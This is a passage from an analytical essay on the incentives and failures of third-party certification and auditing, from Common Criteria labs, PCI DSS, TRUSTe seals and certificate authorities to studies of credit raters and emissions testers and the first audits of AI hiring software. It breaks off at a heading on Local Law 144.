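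Mutual recognition made leniency in one country a problem for buyers in all of them. Anderson reports that Germany was generally considered almost impossibly difficult, that the Netherlands was in the middle, and that Spain and Hungary let their laboratories give vendors an easy time. A German evaluation cost perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. Officials could not discuss these differences in public without offending an ally. Anderson offers no data for this ranking, and he wrote or co-wrote all three of these critical works, so they should not count as independent sources. Vendors shared some of the complaints. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a director at the security company Symantec said of the Common Criteria, "We're just going through the motions."

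In the worst case these critics describe, the government agency was not involved. British banks told the public that the terminals where shoppers typed their PINs were "Common Criteria evaluated". The protection profile required that tampering with one terminal cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues showed that on one popular model, the Ingenico i3300, a thief could capture PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried them unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but the banks' trade association never submitted the results for certification and kept the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ, which ran the British scheme, said the devices were not certified and therefore not its concern. It could hardly have disciplined a laboratory it could not identify, and it did not stop vendors from calling the terminals certified.

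Competition between certifiers can raise quality as well as lower it. Anderson summarises a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a company picks a certifier, the certifier may demand improvements, and customers then decide whether to buy. The company usually picks the most complacent certifier that customers will still believe. Quality can rise when the certifier cares more about users than about the company, as with some campaign groups that certify sustainable products. Laboratories that depended on vendors' fees had no incentive to put users first, and they had no incentive to stay credible when customers had to buy certified products anyway.

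In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to determine whether stricter evaluation produced safer products. They collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the certified products to a public database of vulnerabilities. They then tested whether products at higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid.

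The assurance level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). It was moderately related to their average severity (−0.28), which was lower at higher levels. The correlation was somewhat stronger (−0.34) for one requirement, the depth of the laboratory's vulnerability analysis.

These figures modestly support the idea that deeper examination catches the worst flaws. They cannot prove it, because products evaluated at high levels may differ in other ways, such as being smaller and simpler. The researchers also left out smartcards, a large group at the high levels, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They also found that about 41 percent of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products were public before the certification date. One vendor took three years after certification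 to fix three such flaws.

### The move to fixed protection profiles

In September 2012 the countries in the recognition arrangement agreed to move towards shared profiles for each type of product, which governments, vendors and laboratories would write together. Their vision statement, CCRA (2012), gives the aim as "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Evaluations that did not use such a profile would get mutual recognition only up to EAL2, and two countries objected to that limit.

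The United States went furthest and gave up assurance levels. It requires "exact conformance", under which every product of a given type must meet the same profile, with no requirement added or left out. In one of Patel's examples, the profile requires a device to store its security logs locally. If the device cannot, the evaluation has to wait until the vendor builds the feature. Under the old rules, the vendor could have left the claim out of its security target. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria made exact conformance part of the international standard.

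Examinations became shallower even as the criteria became firmer. According to Lipner, the governments had decided that studying a product's design in detail brought no benefit, since researchers kept finding security holes in evaluated products as easily as in others. Laboratories now ran specified tests of specified functions. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the main work of the Orange Book years, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

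A fixed list of tests makes it harder for a laboratory to be lenient, but also harder for it to investigate something suspicious that is not on the list. Vendors still had influence over the list. Anderson argues that outside Europe they captured the process, and cites Japanese fax machines that were certified for working as ordinary fax machines, with no encryption. Britain had promoted the shared profiles, but by 2017 its officials had concluded that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019.

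Vendors also kept some control over what was evaluated. Patel describes security targets that assign functions to the product's surroundings, for example by assuming that the customer's directory server will check passwords. Each assumption may be reasonable, but a vendor who makes enough of them leaves the laboratory little to examine.

### ISO/IEC 27001

The Common Criteria certify products, so many companies that stored other people's data turned to ISO/IEC 27001 to show how their organisation managed security. The standard grew out of BS 7799, a code of good practice for information security that the British Standards Institution published in 1995. Auditors could not pass or fail a company against a code of advice, so in 1998 the institution added a second part with requirements for a management system. That part became the basis for ISO/IEC 27001, first published in 2005.

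The company first defines the scope of its management system. It assesses the risks within that scope, decides how to treat them, and compares its chosen controls with a list in the standard's annex. It then writes a "statement of applicability", in which it identifies the listed controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. An accredited certification body reviews these documents and then visits to check whether the company follows them. It returns for smaller visits each year and repeats the full audit every three years.

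A certificate's scope limits which operations the auditor examines, and the statement of applicability limits which controls apply to them. A company that sells payroll software might certify only "hosting operations at the Leeds data centre", which leaves its programmers in Bristol outside the scope. It can then omit the controls on secure programming from its statement of applicability and truthfully justify this by saying that nobody in Leeds writes software. The auditor can find every requirement met while a programming error in Bristol exposes every customer's salary data. A careful buyer would notice the word "hosting", because the certificate states the scope. To learn which controls were left out, the buyer has to ask for the statement of applicability, which the company does not have to share.

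Anderson calls ISO/IEC 27001 "about as useless" as the Common Criteria. He writes that almost all large security breaches happen at certified firms, where an auditor accepted something that was wrong, because auditors have to rely on what the firm tells them. He cites no figures, and even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence against the standard, because large companies are more likely than small ones both to hold certificates and to suffer large breaches. A better test would compare similar companies with and without a certificate. His point about auditors relying on the firm is stronger, because an auditor with a few days on site and a file of policies learns mostly what the staff choose to explain.

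Two cheaper checks developed alongside the standard. The British government's Cyber Essentials covers only the most basic protections, and Anderson says it costs £300 for a self-assessment that an outsider validates. Bitsight, a private company, scans the internet for signs such as unpatched servers and turns them into a single score for each company, which insurers use. It does not need the company's permission or cooperation, so the company cannot narrow the scope or influence the examiner. However, its scans cover only what is visible from outside. Anderson reports that a deliberately vulnerable server, set up for a school hacking contest, could cut its owner's score by more than 10 percent.

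### Payment cards

The card networks had more power over the companies they wanted assessed than any buyer of a certified product had over its maker. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other networks agreed on a common standard for protecting card data, PCI DSS. A network imposes the standard by contract on the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank imposes it on the shop. Fines pass down the same chain, and a shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards.

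Many of the requirements are specific enough that a merchant can clearly fail them. For example, a merchant may not keep a card's three-digit security code after the bank has approved the payment. A large merchant typically hires an assessor from a list kept by the PCI Security Standards Council, while a small one fills in a questionnaire. The Council, which the card networks founded in 2006, trains the assessors and can remove them from the list, but the merchant chooses which listed firm to hire and pays it.

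In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops across the United States, disclosed that intruders had been stealing card data from its network. The company had passed its most recent security assessment. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies that March, and maintained that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, blamed the assessors for telling him the company was secure.

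The argument resumed after intruders took about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013. Target's chief executive said that the company had obtained its certification that September. Two banks sued Target and the security firm Trustwave. They claimed that Trustwave had vouched for Target's systems, but they dropped the case within weeks, so no court examined the quality of the assessment.

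Even if Visa's statement was accurate, it did not show whether the assessments were any good. The standard has hundreds of requirements that a company must meet at all times, and an investigator who arrives after a theft will usually find one that was not met. That finding is equally consistent with a company that grew careless after the assessment, an assessor who missed the problem, or a standard that omitted the weakness the thieves used. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to examine the assessor's files from before the breach.

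The card networks also had an interest in finding that a breached company had not complied. If a fully compliant company could lose 40 million card numbers, their standard would look inadequate, whereas a lapse by the company left it liable for the losses. Anderson sees this shift of liability as the main function of such standards, which in his view protect the bank more than the merchant. Cardholders had the least say. Murdoch and colleagues, who helped bank customers dispute fraudulent payments, found that banks cited the certification of their equipment as evidence against customers but often withheld the reports. Anderson does credit the payment-card standards with coping with software updates, which neither the Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 could do.

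### TRUSTe seals

No card network backed website privacy seals. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, let a website display its seal for a fee if the site's privacy practices met TRUSTe's rules. Visitors neither paid nor chose TRUSTe, and they rarely had any way to check its work. Harvard researcher Benjamin Edelman (2006) argued that tough rules were especially unlikely where a certifier "get[s] paid for each certification" and earns nothing by rejecting an applicant.

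In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman tested how the sealed sites behaved. He started with a list of more than 500,000 popular websites from an internet provider and noted which ones TRUSTe certified. He measured trustworthiness with SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots downloaded programs from websites to look for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe sites as untrustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the version published in 2009, reports that this was more than twice the rate among uncertified sites.

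Edelman repeated the comparison among "complex" commercial sites only, because companies whose sites have shops and registration forms may be more likely than those with simple pages both to seek a seal and to send spam. The difference remained statistically significant, and he concluded that the seal attracted the wrong applicants. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, but a dubious one gains visitors' trust and, if the checks are light, can get the seal for about the same price. Anderson and Fuloria argue from the economics of signalling that a certificate is informative only if it costs less for a good company to obtain than for a bad one.

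The study has limits. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site can send a lot of email without violating its privacy policy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. About 19 in 20 of the sealed sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so a visitor who saw the seal was probably on a harmless site. A comparison at one point in time cannot distinguish bad sites seeking the seal from TRUSTe failing to police the sites it had already certified.

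TRUSTe disputed the study's assumptions and said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It acknowledged that, as an accreditation programme, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. TRUSTe also said that some of the offenders Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that one had appeared on its public customer list because of a database error. Visitors who checked that list to verify a seal would have been misled. Datamation's *how trustworthy is the truste logo* named other sites from Edelman's analysis, including one that, according to SiteAdvisor, sent up to 320 emails a week to anyone who entered an address.

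Edelman found a better record than TRUSTe's at BBBOnLine, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American business group that handles consumer complaints. Both programmes certified websites that had applied to them, so payment by the applicant does not by itself explain TRUSTe's results. BBBOnLine had somewhat stricter requirements, and the Bureau had a reputation with consumers to protect.

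The first serious penalty came from outside the industry in November 2014, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The company had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop making such misstatements.

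The FTC brought its case against TRUSTe over annual checks that TRUSTe had promised but not carried out. It used a law against deceiving consumers, which let it hold TRUSTe to the company's own description of its work. The case would have been much harder to bring if TRUSTe had promised less, or had done every annual check, even carelessly.

### Certificate authorities and the browser makers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. (These are unrelated to certificates of compliance.) The browser accepts the certificate if the authority is on a list of trusted authorities kept by the maker of the browser or operating system. Any authority on the list can vouch for nearly any website,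 so one careless authority puts users of all those sites at risk. To stay on the list, an authority must regularly submit audit reports from an auditor that it chooses and pays.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits. In July 2011 an intruder broke in and issued hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used one for Google's websites to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of it in late August after an Iranian user reported a warning in his browser. The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar's public servers ran outdated software and that an intruder could reach its certificate-issuing machines with a single weak administrator password. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

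This was about as harsh a punishment as an authority could face, but it fell on the company and not on its auditors. Five years later the browser makers went further. On 17 August 2016 the security team of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Google that the Chinese authority WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google (2016) says this report started its investigation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was also examining WoSign and StartCom, a second authority that WoSign had quietly bought.

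Mozilla found that the two authorities had backdated certificates. Browser makers had banned new certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing and insecure method of signing, from the start of 2016, so a certificate dated 2015 would escape the ban. The Register (2016) described a StartCom certificate for an Australian payments company that first appeared in a public log in June 2016 but carried an earlier date. Google had started these logs, called Certificate Transparency, so that anyone could see what the authorities were issuing. Mozilla could therefore compare the auditors' reports with evidence that neither the authorities nor the auditors controlled.

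Mozilla wrote that the auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". It announced on a public mailing list that it would distrust new certificates from both authorities and stop accepting audits by that office. From June 2017, WoSign could apply again with new root certificates, once it had completed a list of required actions. Google and Apple also withdrew trust from the two authorities.

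No Common Criteria laboratory is known to have met a similar fate, and the browser makers' position explains much of the difference. They did not depend on fees from certificate authorities, and false certificates harmed their own users. They could also change their lists without anyone's agreement, while a government that disowned a laboratory would have cast doubt on its own certificates and perhaps offended an ally. The card networks had similar power over merchants, but their rules also decided who paid for a theft, and outsiders had no public log against which to check an assessor's work.

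Even so, browser makers could not remove an authority at once without causing warnings on every website that used its certificates, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. Mozilla therefore began by refusing only new certificates, and removed the old WoSign and StartCom roots with Firefox 58, in January 2018. An authority with far more customers than WoSign would have been harder to punish. The ban on the auditor covered only one office of a worldwide firm, and authorities continued to choose their own auditors from those that remained.

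## Studies of auditors chosen and paid by those they audit, 2009–2016

Critics of the Common Criteria laboratories could explain how letting vendors choose their examiner might reward leniency, and they could point to some bad cases, but they had few measurements. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 gave economists a reason to study the same arrangement in another market. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, had given top grades to many mortgage-based securities that then collapsed. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The companies selling the securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

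Like auditors, credit rating agencies and garages that test exhaust fumes are chosen by the party they examine, and somebody else relies on their results, though a credit rating is not an attestation and an exhaust test has little in common with an accounting firm's work. These markets are also easier to study than computer security because researchers have some way to tell whether the examiner was right. A bond eventually defaults or is repaid, and a second inspector can test the same chimney.

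### When leniency pays

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro work out when a rating agency would lie. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency sets a fee, *f*, and studies the investment, reaching the right answer with probability *e*. It then proposes a rating, and the company pays the fee only if it chooses to publish the rating.

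No company would pay to publish a bad rating, so an agency that privately concludes an investment is bad earns nothing if it says so and earns *f* if it calls the investment good. If the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth *R*. The chance of this is *e* × *p*, where *e* is the probability that the investment really is bad and *p* is the probability that a bad investment defaults. The agency therefore inflates the rating when *f* is greater than *e* × *p* × *R*.

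An auditor normally collects its fee whatever it concludes, so its reward for leniency comes later, when the client decides whether to hire it again. The condition, adapted to auditors, is that an auditor gains from leniency when the profit from clients who would otherwise leave exceeds the chance of exposure times the resulting loss.

Suppose that a firm auditing AI customer-service agents finds serious faults at ten clients in one year. If it reports them all, six of the clients will move to an easier auditor. Each of the six would have brought the firm $50,000 in future profit, so leniency is worth $300,000. The firm estimates a 5 percent chance that its leniency will be exposed, which would cost it $4 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. Leniency therefore has an expected net gain of $100,000. The table changes one feature of this invented case at a time.

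| Situation | Gain from leniency | Expected loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300,000 | $200,000 | Leniency |
| There are few rivals, so only two clients would leave | $100,000 | $200,000 | Strictness |
| An outside body re-examines more files, so the chance of exposure is 10 percent | $300,000 | $400,000 | Strictness |
| Some buyers insist on strict auditors, so a strict firm would gain three new clients | $150,000 | $200,000 | Strictness |
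| The firm is new and would lose only $1 million | $300,000 | $50,000 | Leniency |
| Price competition halves the profit per client, and the loss from exposure stays the same | $150,000 | $200,000 | Strictness |
| Price competition halves both the profit per client and the loss from exposure | $150,000 | $100,000 | Leniency |

The last two rows differ in what the auditor stands to lose if exposed. If it would face a fine or a lawsuit, cheaper audits make a client less worth keeping but leave the penalty unchanged. If it would mainly lose future business, cheaper audits make that business less valuable, so the firm has less reason to protect its reputation.

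Few auditors would do this calculation, and the example leaves out conscience and professional training. It also leaves out the hours a lenient auditor saves, which would add to the gain. But an auditor makes many small decisions, such as how many conversations to sample or whether a late account closure matters, and a partner worried about losing a client can settle each one in the client's favour without lying.

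In the example, competition affects how many clients would leave. Its effect is less simple in the rating model, where Bolton and colleagues find that a monopoly agency can gain more from inflating a rating than either of two competitors can, because a second favourable rating adds less to what investors will pay than the first. A monopolist probably also has more to lose if investors catch it. When the researchers extend the model to two periods, so that an agency caught inflating loses the next period's profits, the condition for telling the truth is the same with one agency as with two.

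The share of "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value, matters more for the agency's honesty. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and won't pay extra for an inflated rating, so all the profit from inflation comes from trusting investors. The model therefore predicts more inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad investments fail. It also predicts more inflation for large and repeat customers.

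### Shopping among honest auditors

Standards can fall even if every examiner is honest. In a 2009 model by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, rating agencies report what they find, but their findings vary, so a company can collect several ratings and publish the best. Ratings differ more for more complex investments, which increases what the company gains by shopping around.

Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each honest auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing it. A company that hires one auditor has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If it can hire several, drop those who find the flaw, and keep their findings private, its chance of getting at least one clean report is 49 percent with three auditors and 67 percent with five. These figures assume the auditors' errors are independent. Hiring more auditors helps the company less if they all use the same checklist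 and miss the same things.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, competition between rating agencies does harm mainly by letting companies shop for ratings. Two truthful agencies could give investors more information than one, but a company can publish a good rating from one and hide a bad rating from the other. Two truthful agencies therefore serve the market less well than one truthful monopoly, though better than a monopoly that inflates its ratings. The case against competition thus depends on the monopolist being honest.

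In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three largest rating agencies under which companies pay for a rating before the agency does its initial analysis. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because the fee no longer depends on the result, but the company can still withhold a rating it dislikes. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also make agencies disclose every rating they produce. They caution that an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do careful work, so somebody has to check its methods, and the same applies to auditors.

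An equivalent rule for audits would require providers to disclose every engagement they begin, including those they end early. A customer cannot learn from a SOC 2 report whether an earlier auditor was about to qualify its opinion.

### Fitch and credit ratings

In the early 1970s, rating agencies stopped charging the people who read their ratings and began charging the companies they rated, around the time that cheap photocopying let readers share ratings without paying. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed much smaller until new managers recapitalised it in 1989, and from 1997 it grew partly through mergers. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

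In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used data from 1995 to 2006 to study how Moody's and S&P responded to a new competitor, Fitch. They compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average market share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, road and pipeline transport.

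The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed individual firms over time and controlled for their finances, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more reason to care about their ratings.

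Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated "investment grade", compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Ratings also explained less of the differences in interest between bonds. These findings matter more than the upgrades, because investors could in principle adjust for ratings that were all one step too high, but not for ratings that separated safe firms from risky ones less well.

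Nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random, so something else might explain both its growth and the weaker ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities:

- Fitch might have grown fastest in booming industries, but its share was unrelated to borrowing or profits.
- It might have attracted firms that already had good ratings, but the bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two.
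- Defaults might have been harder to predict in the industries it entered, but company accounts predicted them as well there as elsewhere.

Shopping for ratings does not explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond sold to the public, whether or not the company pays, and a company cannot suppress their ratings. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects, as in the last row of the table above.

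Later work casts doubt on this conclusion. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share. They found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after controlling for industry characteristics that the data do not record directly. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries. The result therefore seems to depend on how researchers control for the remaining differences, which makes it a weak basis for a general law about competition.

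The effect of competition may also depend on which agency gains market share. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a newer agency, did. DBRS appears to have been relatively lenient, so the older agencies did not simply copy it.

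### Emissions tests in New York

The evidence on car emissions tests is stronger, because researchers had far more data and could compare garages that needed customers with garages that did not. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and sets the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. A garage earns the same fee whether a car passes or fails, but it also wants the car owner's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return for the next year's test.

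Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, obtained the results of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates with the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and the neighbourhood.

Each additional garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so even the lowest estimate implies that about one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby competitor had the largest effect, about three times the average, and pass rates kept rising up to roughly the sixth.

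Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as mechanics learning from one another. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that belonged to city governments, universities and utilities and tested only their own vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.

The researchers also found a likely method of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase the codes just before it. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which come back only after the car has been driven for some time. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so this method worked better on the older ones. Having competitors nearby raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect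 on the newer ones, a pattern that is hard to explain without cheating.

Competition raised pass rates more at new garages than at established ones. Each nearby garage raised the pass rate by about 0.07 points at an established garage and by a further 0.22 points at a garage in its first year. The state fixed the price, so new garages could not attract customers with discounts. New garages with no competitors nearby were slightly stricter than other garages. Competition made no detectable difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

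All this happened while the state was actively supervising the garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, with at least one at every garage. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together fewer than two for every hundred garages. In terms of the worked example, the chance of exposure was evidently still too low to make leniency unprofitable for every garage.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from patterns in pass rates rather than observing it, and the average effect of a competitor was small. Because prices were fixed, the study could not test how garages behave when they can also compete on price. Auditors can compete on price, and a price war might push them towards cheap, shallow work instead of deliberate favours.

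Stricter written criteria may not solve the problem. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. The number of results also dropped suddenly at the legal limit, where honest measurements of many different cars should vary smoothly. A regulator that looked only at the new limit would have thought the tests had become much harder to pass.

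### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment can show more directly whether the way an auditor is hired and paid affects its reports. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared this system with a reformed one in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

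Under the reformed system, auditors were assigned to plants at random, so a plant could no longer switch to a more lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors, so the plant no longer controlled the fee. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements, which made an auditor who invented a reading more likely to be exposed.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the standard.

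The plants in Gujarat also reduced their pollution once they could no longer count on a favourable report. This is perhaps the most important result, because an accurate report is useful mainly if somebody acts on it or the audited company expects somebody to.

This is the best evidence that rigour depends on how auditors are hired, paid and checked, and not only on their competence or the wording of the standard. But the reform combined several changes, so it is not possible to tell from the overall result how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the central fund, for example, might not get the same result. The reform also needed a body with the authority to assign auditors, and companies that sell software to other companies are not normally subject to one.

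### Inspectors and audit teams

Financial auditors still depend on their clients for fees, but those with clients listed in the United States face inspection by the PCAOB, even abroad. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls.

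Clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection appears to make audits stricter even without changing who pays. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't. More warnings are not always better, since a nervous auditor might warn about healthy companies.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported more violations when they were better trained and more experienced, and when a team included both men and women. They reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the same factory before. The study could not establish how many violations each factory had, so some of these differences may reflect which teams went to which factories. Returning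 auditors may also have found fewer violations because factories had improved since the last visit.

A scheme can act on these findings by requiring training and rotating individual auditors, even if the client keeps the same firm. Neither measure requires restructuring the audit market.

### When reputation works

Rating agencies have long argued that leniency would hurt their business, which depends on being believed. A former executive of Moody's called its track record "our bread and butter". Some evidence supports this view. A study cited by Becker and Milbourn found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was only beginning to grow.

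Competition can also strengthen reputation. If there is only one auditor, buyers who distrust it have no alternative, so it can survive a scandal. The economist Johannes Hörner showed in a 2002 model that alternatives can make losing a good reputation a real threat.

Two other markets fit this argument better. One study found that the content of insurance companies' ratings improved when S&P began competing with the established agency, A.M. Best. Another found that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. Becker and Milbourn point out that the institutional investors who use this advice pay for it indirectly, while the companies being analyzed do not. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so their clients soon learn who was right, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

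An examiner is therefore most likely to benefit from a reputation for strictness when the people who rely on its results also choose or pay it, can recognise good work, and learn of mistakes soon enough to act on them. The examiner must also expect enough future business to make that reputation worth protecting. Browser makers, who could refuse an auditor's reports and check them against public logs, met most of these conditions.

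Many buyers of SAS 70 reports met none of these conditions. Buyers who filed the reports unread were equivalent to trusting investors, and a provider had no reason to pay more for an auditor whose extra work its customers would never notice. But payment by the audited party does not by itself make an audit lax, as Edelman's comparison of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine showed.

### From tailpipes to AI systems

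Some of these findings should apply to AI audits with little change. The garages in New York became more lenient even though they earned the same fee for a pass and a fail. An AI auditor paid the same fee whatever it concludes can face the same pressure, because it wants clients to renew and to buy other services. A rule against paying for a favourable result would not remove that pressure. The behaviour of new garages is also relevant to a young market in which many auditors are looking for their first clients. However, an AI auditor that can offer a low price has less need to attract clients with leniency.

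Re-checks are harder to apply to AI systems. The teams in Gujarat could measure emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. Some claims about AI systems can be re-checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that three of 300 attempts to extract one customer's data from an AI agent succeeded, a second laboratory can repeat the attempts, provided that the provider has kept the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings.

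If the second laboratory succeeds nine times, its success rate is three times as high, but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. One re-check would therefore be weak evidence of leniency. If re-checks gave a higher rate in 18 of the auditor's last 20 engagements, chance would be very unlikely to explain the pattern. An overseer therefore needs results from many engagements to detect such leniency. It could also look for reported failure rates that cluster just below the permitted limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat.

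Other conclusions cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. An auditor may have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate against misuse that has not yet happened, or whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in untested situations. Two careful auditors can disagree about such questions, so disagreement is weak evidence that one of them was lenient. A provider also has more to gain from shopping for a favourable auditor when auditors disagree, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. An overseer can still check whether the auditor ran the tests it described, had the necessary access and gave reasons that follow from the evidence, but an auditor can do all of that and still be wrong.

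The chance that a poor audit is exposed also depends on the kind of failure it missed. If a customer-service agent pays improper refunds, its owner may notice within days, and the auditor's mistake may come to light. A rare but catastrophic failure might not occur for years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, and the auditor can argue that it examined a different one. Reputation is therefore the weakest check on auditors for the risks where a mistake would do the most harm, which makes re-checks and public inspection more important for those risks.

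## The first audits of AI systems, 2018–2025

Hiring software was among the first kinds of AI that companies paid outsiders to audit. American employment law already restricted selection methods that screen out one race or sex far more often than another, and regulators had a rule of thumb that auditors could apply. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators look more closely at a selection method if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

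### HireVue and Pymetrics

In 2018 ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, audited Rentlogic, which graded New York apartment buildings, and gave it a seal to display. ORCAA later audited a larger client, HireVue, which sold software that scored job applicants' recorded video interviews. In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. It also said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, its most criticised practice.

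ORCAA had examined only one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and had not looked at the facial analysis. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support a conclusion about all of HireVue's assessments. An audit of one product can be sound, but HireVue had both agreed the scope and written the announcement, which far more people read than the report.

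Pymetrics had applicants play short computer games and compared their results with those of a client's successful employees. It paid researchers at Northeastern University for an audit and gave them access to its source code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reported the findings in 2021, and four of its authors were Pymetrics employees. The researchers checked whether the company tested its models against the four-fifths rule before clients used them, and found that it did.

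The Pymetrics auditors did not examine whether people who did well in the games became good employees. An employer or a rejected applicant might have considered that question at least as important as whether the software satisfied the four-fifths rule, since software that picked applicants at random would also satisfy it. The auditors had much better access than most, but their results covered only the claim that the company had asked them to check.

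*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that in older kinds of auditing, too, auditors have struggled to get access and companies have been able to keep findings secret.

### Local Law 144

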